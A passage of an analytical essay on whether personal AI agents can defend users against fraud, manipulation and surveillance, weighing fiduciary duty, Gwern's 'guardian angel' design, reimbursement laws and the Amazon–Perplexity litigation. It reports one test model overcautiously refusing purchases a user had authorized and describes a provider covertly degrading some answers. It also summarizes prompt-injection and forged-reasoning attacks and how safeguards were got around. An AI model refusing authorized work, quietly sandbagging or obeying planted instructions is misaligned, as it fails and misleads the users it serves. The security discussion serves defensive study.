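The last two proposals concern trust between agents. Credentials would certify what an agent can do and trace its actions, probably under a pseudonym, to a person or company that others can hold accountable. Clearinghouses, independent services through which agents' transactions pass, would look for fraud, collusion and planted instructions. A user could tell her agent to deal only with agents of equal ability, which might have spared some of Anthropic's employees the losses they didn't notice. The paper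 argues that clearinghouses would not become platforms themselves, because each would do only one job, while platforms bundle many. This is not very reassuring, because the paper models clearinghouses on the payment system, and card networks have a good deal of power over shops although they do only one job.

Kapoor and colleagues answer three groups of objections. The first is that platform agents may not be a problem. They may stay too unreliable or expensive to catch on, shops and news sites may block them, or people may prefer them for the convenience and good security that big companies offer. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some of the predicted harm is a reason to move toward advocates, as far as safety allows.

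Other critics doubt that advocates are feasible, because nobody has solved how to make an agent reliably loyal, earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have often failed, and a company that builds advocates has the same reasons as any other to stop siding with its users. The paper concedes most of this and points to its remedies. It adds that agents can work across platforms, so a small company could weaken the platforms without anyone's permission.

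The remaining objection is that advocates don't address more serious problems, such as fraud, weapons development and failures that spread among many agents, and may even encourage criminals. The paper replies that advocates are meant only to prevent the harms of platform agents and that, with suitable safeguards, they would leave nobody worse off. But if the open models that advocates need also help swindlers, fraud victims are worse off. The paper suggests using defensive agents to catch malicious ones, though it has no evidence that this would work.

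The paper mostly makes predictions, and real products so far offer better evidence of incentives than of harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's whole shopping history. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, so it has a motive and an opportunity to steer them. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

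This strongly supports premise 5 when the agent's maker may be the adversary, but much less when the adversary is a stranger. A company that earns money by influencing its customers is a poor guard against that influence, and a company that collects their data is a poor guard against surveillance. But the maker of a shopping agent gains little when a fake bank caller empties a customer's account, and an agent that takes commissions on hotels could still recognize the call as fraud.

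### Fiduciary duty and loyalty by design

The law already requires some powerful experts to serve the people who rely on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) defines a fiduciary as a trusted agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward a principal. Some legal scholars justify this duty by the principal's vulnerability, since a patient who trusts a doctor with her body can't supervise the treatment. Others emphasize the cost of writing detailed contracts. No client can write a contract that covers every decision her lawyer might face, so the duty fills the gaps with what the two would have agreed to if they could have negotiated everything.

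Both reasons apply to AI agents. Users can't foresee most of an agent's choices, and hardly anyone reads the terms of service. Benthall and Shekman add that a system trained to maximize clicks can learn to present choices so that people agree without understanding them, even if no designer intended this.

Loyalty and care are separate duties. A trustee who takes nothing for herself must still invest as a prudent investor would. An agent fails in loyalty if it takes a kickback, and in care if it is fooled by a planted instruction. The self-defense argument needs the agent to fulfill both duties, although premise 5 mentions only loyalty.

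In Benthall and Shekman's proposed procedure, a designer first identifies the system's context and principals. The designer then assesses the principals' best interests, combines those interests if there are several principals, and builds the system to serve them with loyalty and care. The gambler's example shows how hard it is to assess someone's interests. Fiduciary law makes this easier by dealing with one field at a time. Experts largely agree on how to invest prudently, but there is no such standard for a whole life, so it is easier to say what a fiduciary agent should do about pensions than about everything.

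Software can't owe a legal duty, because it isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as finance and health care. They would have to

- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent;
- keep it from steering users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
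- use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Consumer Reports uses the same idea in its account of loyalty by design. It distinguishes the AI agent from the "agentic system", which also includes the organization that runs the agent. Users must be able to trust this whole system. The user, the system and the businesses it deals with form what Consumer Reports calls an iron triangle. Consumer Reports wants guarantees at five levels: the operator's bylaws, its handling of data, the agent's instructions and tools, its communication with other agents, and the way it proves identity and makes payments. On this view, a well-behaved model isn't loyal if the company running it sells its users' data.

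Pentland believes that existing law provides a duty of loyalty, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose that duty on developers and deployers, because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. In their view, legislators or regulators would have to act. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm users, but in August 2026 it was still a discussion draft.

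Greenwood proposes that companies promise specific loyal behavior in their contracts. In April 2026 none of the four leading consumer AI products came with such a promise, and even Consumer Reports disclaims any fiduciary relationship with its users in its user agreement. But companies can evidently accept limited duties as a customer's agent when customers insist on them. Those that sell software to law firms often do, because otherwise the firm might lose the legal privilege that keeps its clients' communications confidential.

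He also tested whether a model would follow such a contract. He put its duties into the instructions of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and gave it 40 consumer tasks, such as recommending a television while its provider earned a 3 percent commission on some brands. Another model judged that it behaved properly in 33 of them. Most of the failures came from too much caution, such as refusing to go ahead with a purchase the user had clearly authorized. Only two tasks tested its response to a kickback, and it passed both. This suggests that a model will act loyally when its instructions tell it to, but the test doesn't show what happens when a company writes different instructions.

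Enforcement is another weakness. A customer who overpays by $25 probably won't notice and wouldn't sue if she did, so Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want to rely on private lawsuits alone. They also want agents to carry verifiable identities and companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Outside testing could help too, and Consumer Reports' *CR Innovation Initiative* lists benchmarks for the duty of loyalty among its plans.

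### Guardian angels

Gwern wants a model's loyalty to come from sharing its user's values. Most chatbots that remember their users add short notes, such as where someone lives, to the text the model reads before it answers. He thinks such notes are too shallow and that even a very long prompt can't hold a lifetime of letters and decisions. A guardian angel would instead store what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

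The agent would start as a model trained on varied text, without a fixed assistant personality. Further training on the user's emails, chats and past sessions would teach it to predict what she would write. To do this accurately, it would have to learn her preferences and values as well as her style.

After that, Gwern would keep training it with dynamic evaluation, an older technique in which a model learns from new text as it arrives. Learning new things can make a network forget old ones, but he thinks large models mostly avoid this if the developer mixes in some old data, which takes perhaps 5 percent more computation. A model can also memorize a sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere. To prevent this, the guardian angel would rewrite new material in several ways, quiz itself on it and train on the results.

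It would also ask its user questions. People's days are repetitive and reveal little about what they would do in unusual situations, so a well-chosen question can teach more than weeks of observation. One way to choose questions is to train several slightly different copies of the model and ask the user when they disagree about what she would want, since disagreement indicates uncertainty. The system then trains on her answer so that it won't make the same mistake again. The questions should dwindle to a few hard ones a day.

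Gwern would run the system on dedicated, tamper-proof servers in the cloud. He doesn't expect people to run it at home, where relatives and thieves can reach the machine, the power fails, and few people want to maintain a server. The cloud server's hardware produces cryptographic proof of the software it is running, a process called attestation. The user's device can check the proof before sending anything, so she doesn't have to take the company's word for what is running. The continual training would make the system more than three times as expensive to run as an ordinary model of the same size, though he thinks a smaller model might be enough with that training.

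No guardian angel exists yet. In the summer of 2026, Gwern was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own writing, including more than a million chat messages. He admits that current chatbots imitate him badly, which he blames on the training that turns them into assistants.

A reader of the essay objected that copying someone's values doesn't reliably produce an ally, because many desires are about oneself. If a man wants to be promoted, an agent that copies his desire exactly will want its own promotion, just as two brothers with identical tastes may fight over the same house. The agent has to aim at the man's promotion, and that commitment must come from something other than imitation. The reader also thought that Gwern's goal of imitating the user's work "but with higher quality" hides most of the difficulty of aligning AI. Gwern thinks the agent only has to stay close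 to its user's values for one human lifetime, and that it can ask the user when in doubt.

The objection seems right. Shared values help an agent guess what its user would say if she knew the facts, but they don't replace serving her. They also don't help the gambler unless someone decides which of her wishes the agent should learn. Gwern would leave that decision to her, since he doesn't want developers to limit what users may want.

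### Knowing the user and resisting prompt injection

An agent may be loyal to its user until it reads a prompt injection, such as a command in a web page to forward her last ten emails. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* offers an explanation for why agents obey such text. A language model receives its input as a single stream of text, with labels marking which parts come from the user and which from a tool such as a web browser. The researchers found that models judge the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its label, so a command on a web page works because it sounds like something a user would write. They also inserted fake reasoning, written in the model's own style, into prompts and tool outputs. The models treated it as their own thoughts, and the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time against frontier models.

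Gwern speculates that the assistant personality makes models more likely to obey planted text. An assistant serves anyone, and almost any request would be proper for some user somewhere, so sending a file of passwords to a stranger in Russia doesn't seem absurd in that role. He suggests that a model trained to be one particular person would have no reason to send the file, and could read the planted text as someone reads a phishing email, without obeying it.

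Readers replied that a persona is a thin layer over a model that continues whatever text it is given. A guardian angel might ignore a direct order but still give in to text that seems to reveal something new about its own personality, or that offers to teach it to reflect better on its preferences. Gwern emphasizes that his persona would be in the weights, but the usual assistant persona is also trained into the weights, and attackers regularly get past it.

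Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly. Three recent papers on personas bear on it, and their results are mixed.

- *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised the share of attacks it refused on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. These were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and almost three in ten still got through.
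- In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a model told that it was a non-programmer sometimes declined to write code, though nothing in its instructions said to. An identity can therefore make a model turn down work that doesn't suit it, as Gwern expects. But a comparable model from another company hardly changed at all.
- *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) supports the objectors. It describes training as selecting one persona from many, and notes that a persona which rarely appears by default may still appear when a prompt asks for it.

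The first two results come from personas described in a prompt, a method Gwern considers inadequate. A fair test would train one copy of an open-weight model on a single person's writing and another as an ordinary assistant, then attack both. The attackers would have to adapt to each copy, because attacks written for assistants would make the guardian angel look safer than it is.

They should also try writing in the user's style. If models identify a speaker by how the text sounds, a model trained to think in its user's voice might mistake a good imitation of that voice for its own thoughts. Gwern has published millions of words, so anyone could train a model to write fake notes from him. Although his agent might be harder to order about than an assistant, it might also be easier to impersonate.

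Knowing whom it serves also doesn't protect an agent from false information. The Arup employee whom criminals deceived knew who he was and which company he worked for, but he was wrong about who was on the video call. A guardian angel could make a similar mistake out of loyalty to the family if it receives a convincing message that seems to come from its user's sister, asking for a code because she has lost her phone.

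Agents' results varied in evaluations from 2025 and 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed well in Microsoft's simulated market, where several other models did not, but the forged-reasoning attack shows that a new method can still get past strong models. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) question whether the usual defenses teach models to tell speakers apart or only to recognize known tricks. If models only recognize known tricks, a good score on old attacks is weak evidence that they will resist new ones. Some security researchers think the weakness is more fundamental. According to Evron, in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure.

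### The cost of a hijacked defender

An attacker who takes over a personal agent leaves its user worse off than if she had never had it, whereas a failed spam filter leaves her roughly where she would have been without one. The attacker only has to redirect the agent, which already has her passwords and her permission to act. A swindler who phoned her would first have to learn about her, win her trust and persuade her to act. The hijacked agent can also hide a theft by deleting the bank's warning, or tell her that a fraudulent message is safe. She has probably also become less careful, because the agent was supposed to do the checking for her.

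Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, describes the data such an agent needs as a deeply detailed personal dossier. He distinguishes read attacks, in which someone learns what the dossier contains, from write attacks, in which someone changes it. If an attacker replaces a plumber's account number with his own, for example, the agent pays the attacker while faithfully following its user's instructions. A guardian angel would be especially exposed to write attacks because it trains on what it reads. A planted sentence that an ordinary agent forgets at the end of a session could become a lasting part of the guardian angel's picture of its user.

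Users install some malicious software themselves, so an attacker may not have to plant it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in November 2025, can be extended with add-ons called skills. Researchers who examined collections of skills for such agents found that 12 to 20 percent of the skills were intentionally harmful, according to Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*.

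Whether an agent is still worth having depends on how often it fails and how much it can lose. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a successful fraud without the agent, *q* the chance with it, and *L* the usual loss. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a hijacking and *H* the loss from one. Leaving aside the agent's price, the user comes out ahead on average if *hH* < (*p* − *q*)*L*. Suppose a man has a 5 percent yearly chance of losing $2,000 to fraud, and his agent reduces it to 1 percent. The agent saves him $80 a year on average. If a hijacker could take $40,000, the chance of a hijacking has to stay below 0.2 percent a year for him to come out ahead. If the bank limits the agent to $1,000 a year, the chance only has to stay below 8 percent.

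A spending limit may therefore protect him more than a more loyal agent would. Harm from leaked secrets is harder to limit, because a leaked medical record can't be made private again. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier recommends keeping personal data in a store that the user controls, separate from the AI system, so that users can see what data the system uses and correct it. The firewalls that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested go further by withholding any data that a task doesn't require.

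Both measures conflict with the guardian angel, which absorbs everything about its user into its weights, where she can't easily inspect or delete it. They also make an agent less able to defend her. An agent that has never seen her family's letters can't leak them, but it also can't notice when a caller claiming to be her grandson gets the family dog's name wrong.

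## Necessity: protection by states, banks, platforms and AI companies

Premise 6 is that protection from states, banks, platforms and AI companies is not enough. If it is enough, people have little reason to accept the risk of a hijacked agent. The premise may be true of some threats and false of others, because a company may protect its customers well from fraud but have no wish to protect them from its own advertising.

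### The case for protecting people in common

A personal agent has access only to what reaches its user. If a swindler calls 10,000 people in a morning, each person's agent can examine only one call, which may seem harmless, while the phone company has a record of 10,000 short calls from the same number. If forty victims send money to one account, the bank that holds the account can notice the pattern and freeze it without knowing what the swindler told them. Shared defenses also protect people who never thought they needed protection. Banks can also return stolen money to victims, which filters can't do.

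Jeff McMahan gives a further reason to prefer common protection to private guns in *Why Gun ‘Control’ Is Not Enough* (2012), an essay for The New York Times. He argues that criminals respond to an armed public by getting better weapons and using them more readily. People with guns may then be safer than without them, but people without guns become more and more vulnerable. The police lose power as private gun ownership spreads, so the unarmed have more reason to arm themselves, and eventually everyone has a gun. At that point, McMahan thinks, everyone is less secure than if only an accountable police force had guns. He concludes that the United States should ban private guns entirely or almost entirely. Chopra (2012), in *Liberal Democracies and Armed Insurrections*, rejects the ban, although he agrees that private guns don't have the good political effects their defenders claim.

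The last part of this argument doesn't apply to software that only filters. If everyone screens their calls, salespeople may lose business, but people don't endanger one another as they do when everyone is armed. Filters also don't weaken the police in the way McMahan has in mind. They could deprive the police of information, since nobody will report a scam that an agent has silently deleted, but designers could fix that by having agents forward what they block.

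McMahan's point about the unarmed does apply here. Swindlers will rewrite their messages until they get past the common filters, and those messages will probably fool unprotected people more easily than the old ones did. Widespread filters might therefore leave some people without them worse off, even though no filter harms a bystander directly.

### What reimbursement and scam-prevention laws have achieved

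Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. They must pay up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five working days. The firm may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it may do neither if the customer was vulnerable to the fraud. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The receiving bank's half probably does more for prevention, because that bank gave the fraudster an account.

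According to the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, victims got back well over 80 percent of the money lost in cases the rule covered during its first months. In 2023, when most refunds depended on a voluntary code, victims got back about two-thirds.

There is less evidence that the rule prevents fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about 186,000 of these frauds in 2024, 20 percent fewer than the year before, but losses fell by only 2 percent, to about £451 million. The rule applied for less than three months of that year, so it explains little of either change. It also doesn't cover payments sent abroad, or money that a victim moves to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends on from there. Many investment frauds, the costliest kind in the FBI's figures, take money through such exchange accounts.

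Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, focuses on what businesses do before a victim sends money. It requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for the worst failures. The government chose banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, including social media, as the first industries. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties. Including platforms makes sense because many frauds begin with an advertisement. In Britain, banks pay for a fraud even when a social network was paid to run the advertisement.

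Australians reported losing A$2.03 billion to scams in 2024, down 26 percent from A$2.74 billion in 2023. The law did not exist yet, so it can't have caused the fall. But the National Anti-Scam Centre, through which government agencies, banks and phone companies share information about current scams, had opened in mid-2023. Between 2023 and 2024, losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third. Comparing two countries can't prove that the centre reduced losses, and people may have changed how much they report. Still, this is better evidence than anyone has for personal agents, whose effect on people's actual losses nobody seems to have measured.

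These schemes don't refute premise 6, since people still lose billions. But the premise compares personal agents with the protection people could have, as well as the protection they have now. If an American loses her savings because her bank has no duty to refund her, a British-style law would address her complaint, perhaps more cheaply than an agent would.

### Whether an agent protects the neighbors

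Even a defense that works for its owner may do nothing for other people, or may send the attacker to them. A thief who sees a lock on a steering wheel can try the next car. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. Lojack also protects people who don't have it, because nothing on the outside of a car shows that it is there. Thieves can't avoid the cars that have one, so stealing any car becomes a little riskier.

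Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. They estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional unit was fifteen times its cost. The owners who paid for the units got less than a tenth of that benefit, so too few people bought them.

Whether defenses are hidden or visible also matters for fraud. Let *c* be a swindler's cost per target, *s* his chance of success with an unprotected person, *G* the amount he takes if he succeeds, and *a* the share of people whose agents would stop him. If he can't tell who has an agent, his average profit per attempt is (1 − *a*)*sG* − *c*. If he can tell, he skips people with agents and averages *sG* − *c* on each of the others, however many agents there are.

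Suppose each attempt costs a scammer $40 in wages and phone time, and 3 percent of unprotected targets send him $2,000. He brings in an average of $60 per attempt, for a profit of $20. If more than a third of people have hidden agents, he loses money on average and has no reason to call anyone, including people without an agent. If the agents are visible, he can avoid the people who have them and still make an average of $20 per attempt on everyone else.

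Personal agents can be of either kind. An assistant that answers the phone and asks who is calling is like the steering-wheel lock, since the swindler can hang up and call someone else. An agent that lets the call through, listens, and speaks up only when the caller asks for a code stays hidden until the swindler has done most of his work. But this agent also has to listen to everything else its user says on the phone.

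Cheap AI weakens both effects. If software makes the attempts for $1 each, hidden agents would have to protect more than 98 percent of people before the swindler lost money, so people without agents would gain almost nothing from other people's. They would not lose much either, because a swindler who can afford to call everybody already does, and a neighbor's call screener brings them no extra calls. Displacement is a bigger danger with frauds that still take human labor.

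Lojack also depended on the police, who followed the signal. If a personal agent blocks a swindler without reporting him, he can still use the same phone number and bank account to target other people. To protect them as Lojack does, the agent would have to report the number and account to companies that can shut them down. Such an agent would therefore add to shared protection but could not replace it.

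### Who can afford a good agent

Gwern's design target for a guardian angel is more than $1,000 a month, far more than protection from fraud would be worth to most people. Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 come to about $80 per American adult. Even if the true losses were ten times as high, an agent costing $12,000 a year would cost fifteen times the average fraud loss it could prevent. Supplying two million people with such agents would cost $24 billion a year, more than the FBI's total for reported losses.

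Gwern doesn't expect people to buy it for that reason alone. He would sell it first to executives and researchers, who should be much more productive with it, and bring out cheaper versions later. He cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of about three a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a $1,000 agent would cost about $37 three years later. But he expects attackers to keep improving, so the $37 agent would face 2029 attackers with defenses from 2026.

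If only expensive agents can stop the best attacks, the people with the least money will be left exposed, and they have the least chance of recovering what they lose. A swindler who finds executives too difficult to defraud may turn to pensioners. This is McMahan's worry about the unarmed again, except that here the unarmed are people who can't afford a good enough agent.

Protecting people from ordinary fraud may not require anything so expensive. A freely available model caught about 93 percent of the scam texts in Lu and Butler's test, and a phone company or phone maker could run something similar for every customer. This defense would be shared, though it would protect people one message at a time. The best reasons for paying Gwern's price concern attacks designed for a particular person, and few pensioners are important enough to attract such attacks as long as they take effort to design.

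### Protectors who owe nothing

People who want their own means of defense often reply that shared protectors may not come and that the law may not require them to. Huemer used Ruth Bunnell's case to make this point about the police in San Jose. The US Supreme Court has since ruled similarly under the Constitution.

Social workers in a Wisconsin county recorded signs for about two years that a man was abusing his son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated the Constitution. It reasoned that the guarantee of due process limits what a state may do to people but doesn't generally oblige it to protect them from one another.

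*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) reached the same result, although a judge had already ordered protection. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband when he took their three daughters. She repeatedly asked the police that night to enforce it. They did not, and he killed the girls. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order.

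These cases are about violence, but a person who loses her savings because the police ignored her report would have at least as much difficulty suing them under the Constitution. The cases show that having a police force doesn't guarantee protection to any particular person. Legislatures can still create duties that the Constitution doesn't contain, such as the one in the British reimbursement rule. A fraud victim in Leeds who meets the rule's conditions has a claim to her money, and her bank can't refuse by saying that it owed protection only to the public at large.

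*DeShaney* makes an exception for people in custody, whom the state must protect because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves. This helps explain why the state may deny McMahan's prisoners guns, provided that it guards them. A similar principle seems fair for agents. A government that bans a tool people use to protect themselves from fraud takes on some responsibility for the frauds the tool would have stopped. It might meet that responsibility by making banks refund the victims. If it bans the tool and offers nothing in return, it looks more like the accomplice in Huemer's example.

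### The withdrawal of Fable 5

An AI company that wants to protect its customers may also have to stop. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for all its customers, according to a company statement quoted in *348 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* (Willison, 2026). The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. A script that the programmer Simon Willison was using to send Fable repeated greetings stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening. Open access returned after 20 days, by Open Source Defense's count.

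Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned they could get around Fable's safeguards essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said the company was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that the model in the demonstration was "working as intended" for cyberdefense. The government's account comes mostly from unnamed sources.

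Someone whose personal agent ran on Fable would have lost its protection within hours because of a dispute she had no part in. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message in Willison's log included an instruction to use one of them, Opus 4.8. An agent that could switch models would have kept filtering scams almost as well as before. The loss would have been more serious for people who needed Fable's particular strength, such as a volunteer using it to find security holes in her own software before an attacker did.

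Anthropic had been less open a few days earlier. Fable's documentation disclosed that when users asked for help building advanced AI models, the company would make the answers less effective without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After protests, it apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. Few people who want a scam filter are building AI models, but the method would work just as well on other requests. A customer can replace a service that shuts down, but if her provider quietly weakens it instead, she may never find out, just as the employees in Anthropic's market test didn't notice which of them had the weaker agent.

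A reader of Open Source Defense's newsletter argued that huge losses and capital needs leave companies like Anthropic and OpenAI very vulnerable to government pressure, and contrasted them with open-weight models that can run on people's own machines. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but a state can still ban its use. Also, as Gwern points out, few people want to run a server at home. For most people, being able to switch providers without losing their data may be more useful protection than owning a server.

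### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Platforms can also obstruct users' agents, and Amazon has been trying to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, and in November 2025 it sued the company under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law.

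On 9 March 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the court threw out the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (Smith, 2026), it concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as her tool. The court based this on how the assistant works. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Judge Milan Smith also warned that under Amazon's reading, customers might face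 criminal charges for helping Perplexity access its site.

This ruling is good for someone who wants an agent to act in her place, but Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and the facts before the court. He left open whether, in other circumstances, Perplexity might control the assistant so closely that the company would count as accessing Amazon's computers. He added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

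Amazon took up that possibility in an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It filed the complaint after MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported another defeat for the company on 10 September. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon go ahead with its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads.

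Amazon presents some of this as protecting its customers. It told the appeals court that Perplexity's assistant might not find them the best price or delivery and that it created security risks. Smith thought the evidence for both was weak, and noted that the customers had chosen to use the assistant. The general worry about security is reasonable, since hijacked shopping agents can do a lot of damage. Amazon also complains that neither Muse nor Perplexity's assistant identifies itself. Third parties have an interest in knowing when they are dealing with a machine, but Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Identifying themselves therefore puts agents at a disadvantage unless some rule also limits a store's power to refuse them.

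The company has other interests as well, since it sells shopping agents of its own. Perplexity, which also has a product to sell, says Amazon objects because an AI agent doesn't look at the advertisements that fill its store, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The dispute shows that a platform can shut out an agent its customers have chosen, and that it is most likely to want to when the agent keeps them from seeing what the platform earns money from. It doesn't show that loyal agents are particularly at risk, because neither Perplexity's assistant nor Meta's is an agent advocate that serves only its user.

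### Which threats call for an agent of one's own

Shared protection works best against payment fraud. Banks and phone companies can see patterns that an individual can't, they lose money or customers when fraud succeeds, and the law can make them pay for their failures. An inexpensive filter is a sensible addition, especially in countries where banks don't refund victims. Slow frauds, in which the scammer befriends the victim over a long period, are harder for a bank to catch because it sees only the payment at the end. A personal agent might notice earlier, but so might a relative.

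Protection against hostile AI also needs to be mostly shared. In AISI's incident, a personal agent could have helped the maintainer check the fake identities, but only AISI could shut down the attacker. An agent that knows its user well is more useful when an attacker targets that user specifically.

People have more need of their own agent when their usual protector is also the threat, as when a platform steers its users or a government spies on its citizens. Laws can prohibit the worst practices, and a browser can block trackers for all its users. But no regulator can monitor every choice an assistant makes about which hotel to show someone and how to describe it. People also need separate agents when they bargain, because a single agent can't get the best rent for both a tenant and her landlord.

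Premise 6 is strongest for manipulation, surveillance by powerful institutions and bargaining, which is also where premise 5 is strongest. This is awkward for the self-defense argument because scams, the clearest attacks, are also the threat people can best guard against collectively. Much manipulation may not count as an attack, and hard bargaining doesn't, so a person who needs her own agent for these will often have to base her claim on fairness or ordinary liberty. Covert surveillance comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

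Where premise 6 fails, people can no longer claim that their agents are necessary for self-defense, but they may still keep them. Buchanan and Stell make the same point about guns in *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, arguing that whether the law should ban guns is a separate question from whether anyone has a moral right to them. A woman whose bank would refund everything a thief took could still want an agent to spare her an afternoon on the phone with him.

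## Defensive and offensive capability: whether they can be separated

A person may keep an agent they don't strictly need, provided it doesn't endanger others. According to Premise 7, people can meet this condition. That depends on what their agents can do and what they refuse to do. Refusals would hardly matter if developers could build an agent that could protect its user but not attack anyone. This would require separability, the possibility of giving someone the means to defend without also giving them the means to attack.

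### Forts and bulletproof vests

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether states could separate defense from attack. He was studying the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. The dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking. Jervis thought it would almost disappear if states also used different weapons for defense and attack, because a state could then make itself safer without threatening anyone.

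Diplomats at disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because whether a weapon looks offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are facing. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that sensible people can still recognize the clear cases on either side, even if the boundary is blurred.

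Jervis largely agreed with Simon. In his account, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. A fort qualifies because it doesn't move. Russia's railway gauge also qualifies, because it was wider than its neighbors' and so made it harder to supply an invading army in either direction. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack. But even a pure defense can help an aggressor. Forts on one border free an army to cross another, and Jervis remarked that criminals as well as police can wear bulletproof vests.

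A program that only sorts its user's incoming mail is defensive, like a fort. An agent that can send messages, open accounts and log in to other computers can also act on other people and their systems. Unlike a fort, software can sometimes switch from defense to attack when given new instructions. For example, someone with a language model that detects scams can often instruct it to write them. For software, it therefore helps to ask about four things separately.

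- Knowledge is separable if someone can know how to defend without knowing how to attack.
- Tools are separable if the program that carries out the defense couldn't carry out an attack.
- Actions are separable if an observer could tell the defensive act from an attack by looking at the act itself.
- Targets are separable if the defense affects only the attacker and does no wrong to anyone else.

A front door lock fails only the test of knowledge, because a good locksmith knows how to pick locks. The lock itself can't be used to break into a house, locking the door isn't an attack, and keeping the neighbors out takes away nothing they had a right to.

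### Five defenses compared

The table applies these tests to five defenses a personal agent might use. "Yes" means people can have the defense without the attack.

| Defense | Knowledge | Tools | Actions | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing who is behind a call | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Wasting a scammer's time with a decoy | No | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
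| Feeding false data to a tracker | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Disabling a scammer's server | No | No | No | Rarely |

A spam filter has to recognize convincing scams, and that ability is also very useful for writing them. A simple filter that only scores messages can't write anything, but a scammer can still use it to test his drafts. Llama 3.3 missed 6.9 percent of the scam texts in Lu and Butler's experiment. If every draft had the same chance of getting through, he would need about 15 on average to find one that did, and a language model could write them in about a minute. A phone company might notice a customer checking hundreds of similar messages on its servers, but nobody would notice if he ran the filter on his own computer. The filter still gets "yes" for actions and targets, because it only handles its user's mail.

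An agent that traces a caller runs the same searches as a stalker, or as a swindler who wants the name of someone's grandson. Whether the tracing is defensive depends on what the agent does next. It can send the number and the time of the call to the phone company, which can investigate without telling the user who called. If it posts the suspect's name and address online, it could send angry strangers to the wrong house, since callers can fake the number that appears on a phone.

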